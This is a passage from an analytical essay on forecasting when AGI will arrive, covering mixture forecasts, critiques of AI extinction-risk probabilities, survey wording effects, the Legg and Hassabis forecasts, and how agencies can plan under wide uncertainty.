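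Planning for uncertainty needs rough weights too, because no plan can work in every scenario. An organization that would need a year to prepare for AI agents with a one-month horizon should start now whichever weights it prefers, because the early end of the interval stayed between 8 and 13 months under every mixture in the table. An investor whose returns depend on those agents arriving before 2031 has a harder decision, because the chance of a later arrival depends almost entirely on the weight given to a stall.

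## What can a forecaster responsibly claim?

The weights in a mixture forecast are guesses, and people disagree about whether governments should act on such guesses. They disagree most about the probability that AI will cause human extinction. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2024) argues that these estimates mislead officials because they lack a sound basis.

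Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a forecaster can justify a probability to a skeptic in only three ways: with past cases, a theory, or personal judgment. Insurers use past cases, estimating a driver's risk from accidents among similar drivers. Astronomers can combine past cases with a theory, because the physics of asteroids lets them extrapolate from thousands of small impacts to the rare huge ones. Narayanan and Kapoor think extinction by AI has no suitable set of past cases and no reliable theory. That leaves personal judgment, which varies enormously. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, the AI experts' median estimate of the extinction risk from AI by 2100 was 3%, and the middle half of their estimates ranged from 0.25% to 12%. The superforecasters' median was 0.38%, even after the two groups had spent months trying to persuade each other.

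A good record on other questions can't show who is right about such small risks. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, except that one never goes below 1%. They calculate that identifying the better forecaster by Brier score with 95% confidence would take around a trillion questions. This assumes that the two forecasters answer different questions. If they answer the same ones, most of the luck cancels out, and by a rough calculation they would need about 80,000. The argument still holds, because answering that many would take 22 years at ten questions a day.

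Their advice about whom to trust has held up less well. They preferred the forecasting experts' estimates to the AI experts', but on the tournament questions that have since resolved, the two groups were about equally accurate, and the superforecasters did worse on AI progress.

### Does refusing a number help?

Many forecasters reply that refusing to give a probability only hides the guess. Suppose a safety rule would cost $1 billion a year and prevent a disaster costing $1 trillion. On a simple comparison of costs and benefits, a government that rejects the rule is acting as if the disaster has less than a 0.1% chance of happening each year. According to a forum summary, *a case for nuanced risk assessment*, a reply by a Metaculus product manager, adds that giving probabilities makes forecasters accountable, since other people can track who is usually right about AI progress.

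Narayanan and Kapoor implicitly make a guess when they write that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction. One reader commented that someone who considers all the forecasts unreliable can't be confident in this claim either.

This reply has limits. The cost comparison gives an upper limit for what the government must believe, and a made-up number is no better as evidence than a hunch in words. Officials also have to explain a costly rule to the people who will pay for it, and "the experts' median was 3%" doesn't explain much. Narayanan and Kapoor's case is therefore much stronger against expensive restrictions than against cheap preparations. Sarma and colleagues point out that defense planners prepare for attacks without first agreeing on how likely they are.

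Narayanan and Kapoor don't object to forecasts of AI milestones, such as test scores and economic effects, because forecasters can build a track record on those. But combining a good milestone forecast with a poor risk estimate still produces a poor estimate. If AGI has a 50% chance of arriving by 2030, and the chance that it then causes a catastrophe could be anywhere from 0.01% to 10%, the combined estimate still spans a factor of a thousand.

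### When nobody knows the date

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which warns that AI could cause human extinction, are just as skeptical about dates, but they think dangerous AI is foreseeable. In *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?*, they distinguish easy predictions from hard ones by comparing AI to nuclear weapons. In 1939, the physicist Leo Szilard could warn the US government that nuclear weapons were coming, but he could not have said that the first would be ready to test in six years. They also think that not knowing when dangerous AI will arrive is no reason to assume it is far off. One of their examples is a 1903 *New York Times* article, published about two months before the Wright brothers flew, suggesting that a working flying machine might take one million to ten million years.

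The logic is sound, but not knowing the date is also no reason to assume that it is close. Their examples also come from technologies that worked, whereas physicists have pursued fusion power since the 1950s and nobody has a commercial plant yet. They also note that Metaculus's median forecast for general AI fell from 2049 to 2037 and then to 2033 between 2021 and 2023. But by Sarma and colleagues' account it was still, or again, about 2033 in early 2026, so forecasters have not steadily moved it earlier.

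"Nobody knows" is also too strong if it means that all forecasts are equally good. A forecaster who can't name the year may still have good reasons to think 2028 is more likely than 2027. Yudkowsky and Soares's call to act soon depends on their belief that smarter-than-human AI would be lethal, which they treat as one of the easy predictions. Many people dispute that belief, and uncertainty about the date doesn't settle whether it is true.

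Sarma and colleagues conclude in a review for RAND that nobody can yet check anyone's calibration on AGI. (They disclose that language models drafted most of the text and that people checked it.) They say no forecasts of AGI have resolved, because it hasn't arrived. That is slightly overstated. Predictions that AGI would exist by some date now past have already failed, so we can identify forecasts that were too early, though not yet any that are too late.

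Their other two reasons are harder to answer. Skill on short, well-defined questions may not carry over to long, vague ones. There is also no evidence on how to weight AI researchers' knowledge of AI against superforecasters' knowledge of forecasting. The review does treat the general shift toward earlier dates as a strong signal, because surveys, prediction markets and computing-based models all show it. The signal is probably weaker than this agreement suggests, since the people behind all three have been watching the same AI models improve.

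### How wording changes the answer

Two medians in the 2023 survey of AI researchers were 69 years apart, and the gap was even wider when the organizers asked the same two questions in 2022. The 2023 survey was the newest that Sarma and colleagues could cite in early 2026, and it took place before reasoning models were released.

| Survey | Machines outperform humans at every task | Full automation of labor | Gap |
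|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

Machines that outperform people at every task should be able to do every job too, so if respondents had a settled view of the future, the two medians would be close together. The medians also shifted between the two surveys, with one moving 13 years earlier and the other 48 years earlier in a single year.

Sarma and colleagues report that different wordings can move the answer by 10 to 15 years, even when the definition stays the same. For example, a question can fix the probability ("In what year will the chance reach 50%?") or the year ("What is the chance within 20 years?"). If it fixes the year, the organizers often have to estimate the median themselves by extending a curve.

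Suppose a researcher gives a 10% chance within 10 years and 30% within 20. If the yearly chance after that equals its average over the first 20 years, the median is 39 years away. If it stays at the higher level of the second decade, the median is 33 years away. If it keeps rising at the same pace, the median is about 29 years away. The researcher's answers are consistent with all three medians.

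A median also hides how much forecasters disagree. Before AI solved a Millennium Prize Problem in 2026, the LEAP panel estimated the chance that this would happen by 2040. The most confident quarter of the experts gave at least 81%, and the least confident quarter gave 30% or less.

### Shane Legg's 65%

Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, has given one of the clearest public forecasts of AGI. In December 2025, he put the chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028 at 50%, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*. In November 2026, Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* reported that he now put the chance above 50%, with 65% as a provisional estimate.

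Minimal AGI means an AI agent that can do the cognitive tasks most people typically do. Legg has also proposed a test for it. The system must pass a broad set of such tasks, and then teams of people with full access to it must search for months without finding a weak point.

The forecast has an event, a probability and a date, but its rule needs more detail before anyone can apply it. The 65% forecast will get a Brier score of 0.12 if the event happens in time and 0.42 if it doesn't. If the search takes six months, a system finished in September 2027 would exist before 2028 but wouldn't pass until 2028. Some readers will also take "by 2028" in the 2025 headline to include 2028 itself, which almost doubles the time available, since 2028 begins in 13 months.

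The search for weak points could matter even more. Attackers with full access to superhuman Go programs kept finding tricks that beat them, and a general AI system has far more places where a flaw could go unnoticed. The 65% figure looks much too high if one strange failure is enough to disqualify a system, but it is easier to defend if only weaknesses that would matter in ordinary work count.

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) offers a possible basis for the first part of the test. The paper, which Legg co-wrote, concedes that no clear framework exists for measuring such progress. According to Burnell's Cambridge talk of the same title, their method divides general intelligence into ten faculties and tests each on tasks kept out of training. A forecaster could turn this into a rule by naming the tasks, a passing score for each faculty and an outside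 judge.

### Demis Hassabis's two to three years

In October 2026 Hassabis, who founded DeepMind with Legg, said he expected AGI in two to three years. *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026), a Chinese news report from 澎湃新闻, lists two of his earlier statements from the same year.

| Date of statement | Forecast | Dates implied |
|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | Very likely within five years | By April 2031 |
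| June 2026 | Three to five years, give or take a year at most | Mid-2029 to mid-2031, or mid-2028 to mid-2032 with the margin |
| October 2026 | Two to three years | October 2028 to October 2029 |

Kanchwala warns in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* that news outlets disagree about Hassabis's earlier figures. If those figures are right, the midpoint of his forecast window for AGI moved more than a year earlier in four months, and the window narrowed from two years to one.

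None of the reports gives a probability, so nobody can score the forecast. If the window is an 80% interval, it is very narrow. The mixture forecast for a one-month time horizon, a milestone much easier to define, had an 80% interval of almost five years. A one-year window for AGI would be more reasonable with a much lower probability.

Hassabis defines AGI as a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. He has proposed what he calls the Einstein Test, in which developers train a system only on knowledge available up to 1911 and see whether it can derive general relativity, as Einstein did by 1915. This would make a good forecasting question, with a strict rule against later hints and a panel of physicists as judges. But it is a poor test of his definition, because almost no human could pass it, and a system that did might still lack other human abilities, such as those needed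 to run a small office.

Hassabis and Legg disagree more than headlines about them suggest. Hassabis's definition of AGI is close to what Legg calls full AGI, which includes exceptional achievements such as new scientific theories. In 2025 Legg expected minimal AGI in about two years and full AGI three to six years after that, or late 2030 to late 2033. Hassabis's forecast range ends more than a year before late 2030. Legg may have moved his dates for full AGI forward since then.

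Both men also help run an organization that is trying to build AGI, so their forecasts are partly plans. The record of late projects is a reason to add some time to those forecasts. But Todd found that company leaders have recently been only slightly too optimistic, so the adjustment shouldn't be automatic.

In September 2026, after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang said that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman said he personally thought "we're there". Neither gave a definition or a test, as AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out. Legg called such claims premature, according to Constantin's *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute* (2026), but neither side can prove the other wrong without an agreed definition.

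### Rules for stating a forecast

A forecaster should write the resolution criteria before choosing a probability, and the criteria should cover how the test is run as well as what it contains. AGI Society reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3, a test in which agents explore unfamiliar environments, with the standard software setup, and 99.9% with a setup that let it keep its reasoning from one step to the next. A forecast that the model would score at least 90% would be right or wrong depending on the setup, which most forecasters wouldn't think to specify.

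Precise criteria can also fail to measure the event people care about. When Narayanan and Kapoor wrote their essay, Metaculus forecasters gave a 96% chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040. The two skeptics agreed with the number because the question was really about graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science, but they thought it was little help in predicting whether AI would replace workers. A forecaster who uses a narrow test should also estimate how likely the wider event is if an AI passes.

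Capability and deployment need separate forecasts. The argument over what counts as a self-driving car shows how long people can disagree when one phrase covers both. Sarma and colleagues advise governments to base security measures on what AI can do, since a model that can help design a pathogen is dangerous before anyone sells it, while much of labor policy can respond to changes in employment.

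A forecast should come with a range and the reasoning behind it. Readers can then replace an assumption they doubt, such as a seven-month doubling time, instead of having to accept or reject a date like 2029 whole. Narayanan and Kapoor also say forecasters should explain their process and evidence, and they think officials should ignore survey averages that come without an explanation.

The forecaster should also say in advance what would change the forecast. Sarma and colleagues suggest that long timelines would need revising if AI systems completed software projects lasting several weeks on their own, or if AI automated more than half of AI research. They don't think either sign should trigger a policy automatically, because AI has already passed many thresholds that once seemed remarkable, and the importance of these was often unclear at the time. It also helps to state what the forecast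 assumes about human choices, because an official can't infer from a 20% chance of some event how much a new law would change that chance.

Forecasters should publish their scores, including the bad ones. Todd's review of his own March 2025 article is a good model because it separates the parts that held up from those that didn't. He had argued that four sources of progress would keep working through 2028, and so far they have. But his forecast of the abilities AI would have by the end of 2026 if the trend continued was too modest, a bias that someone who remembered only the argument would have missed.

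Finally, the number of digits should match what the forecaster knows. Rounding 54.5% to 55% raises the expected Brier score by at most 0.000025, which is too little to detect. Rounding a small probability can matter much more, because changing 0.01% to 1% barely affects the score but makes a disaster a hundred times as likely in a cost-benefit analysis.

### A careless forecast, rewritten

Take the claim "AI will replace software engineers within two years." It doesn't specify which engineers or what counts as replacing them, and it gives no probability. Using the mixture from the previous section, a forecaster in December 2026 could write this instead:

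> There is about a 55% chance that by the end of 2028 a publicly sold AI agent will complete, without human help, at least half of a fixed set of software tasks that each take a skilled person a month. METR or a similar independent group should run the test. The median date is autumn 2028, and the 80% interval runs from late 2027 to summer 2032. The forecast gives a 20% weight to a stall, 50% to the 2019–2025 trend and 30% to the faster trend since 2024, and it assumes that no government stops development. If the time horizon (the length of task that agents can complete half the time) doubles twice by August 2027, the 55% will rise to about 90%. If it grows by only half a doubling, the 55% will fall below 20%. There is also about a 5% chance that by the end of 2028 US employment of software developers will be less than half its 2026 level, according to official statistics. The 5% is a judgment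 made without a model.

Someone who believed the first paragraph and hadn't thought about the second could easily have made the original claim. The 55% is uncertain because it depends on the weights. With more weight on a stall (40/40/20), the same formula gives 40%, and with more weight on the fast trend (10/40/50), 68%. The test is the weakest part of the forecast because somebody would have to create the month-long tasks. A newspaper with room for one line could print "slightly better than even odds by the end of 2028 that AI can do month-long programming tasks", which is still much more informative than the original.

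### Deciding with wide error bars

An interval as wide as late 2027 to summer 2032 can still be useful. Suppose a government agency needs a team to inspect AI agents once the agents can do month-long projects. Having the team ready too early costs $1 million per idle month, while having it ready too late leads to $9 million of damage per month without inspections.

Let F be the probability that the agents have arrived by a given month. Delaying the team by another month saves $1 million if they haven't arrived and costs $9 million if they have, so the delay is worthwhile as long as

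(1 − F) × 1 > F × 9

which is true until F reaches 10%. The team should therefore be ready by the date with a 10% chance, which is 11 months away in the mixture forecast. The median doesn't enter the calculation at all. The table compares the mixture with a forecast that uses only the long-run trend and so has narrower error bars.

| Monthly cost of being early / late | Be ready when the chance reaches | Mixture forecast | Long-run trend only |
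|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million / $9 million | 10% | 11 months | 15 months |
| $5 million / $5 million | 50% | 22 months | 24 months |
| $9 million / $1 million | 90% | 68 months | 36 months |

False confidence can do harm even when the central estimate is good. An agency that relied on the narrower forecast would prepare four months too late in the first case and more than two and a half years too early in the last.

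Estimating the harm from acting too early or too late is harder. Sarma and colleagues give the usual argument that being unprepared for AGI would be far worse than preparing too soon, but they also list harms from acting early that are easy to overlook. Rules written too soon can favor large companies that can afford to comply, discourage open-source work and prevent research whose loss nobody will notice. If such harms made being early as bad as being late, the best date in the example would move from 11 months to 22.

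Extreme stakes cause a different problem. If being late were 999 times as harmful as being early, the agency should be ready when the chance reaches 0.1%. Under the mixture, that happens in between five and six months, but adding a 20% chance of an immediate jump reduces this to less than three. The decision then depends on the tail of the forecast, where there is the least evidence. This part of Narayanan and Kapoor's objection is sound. They compare such reasoning to Pascal's wager, in which even a tiny chance of an infinite loss outweighs everything else.

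An agency can often avoid this problem by splitting the decision. Hiring a few experts and learning to test AI systems is fairly cheap and would be useful whether AGI arrives in 2029 or 2050. Expensive measures that make sense only on a short timeline can wait for stronger evidence, if the agency can introduce them quickly. Sarma and colleagues warn that some can't wait. Governments can watch employment figures before paying for retraining, but the programs take years to legislate and set up, so that work would have to begin before many workers had lost their jobs.
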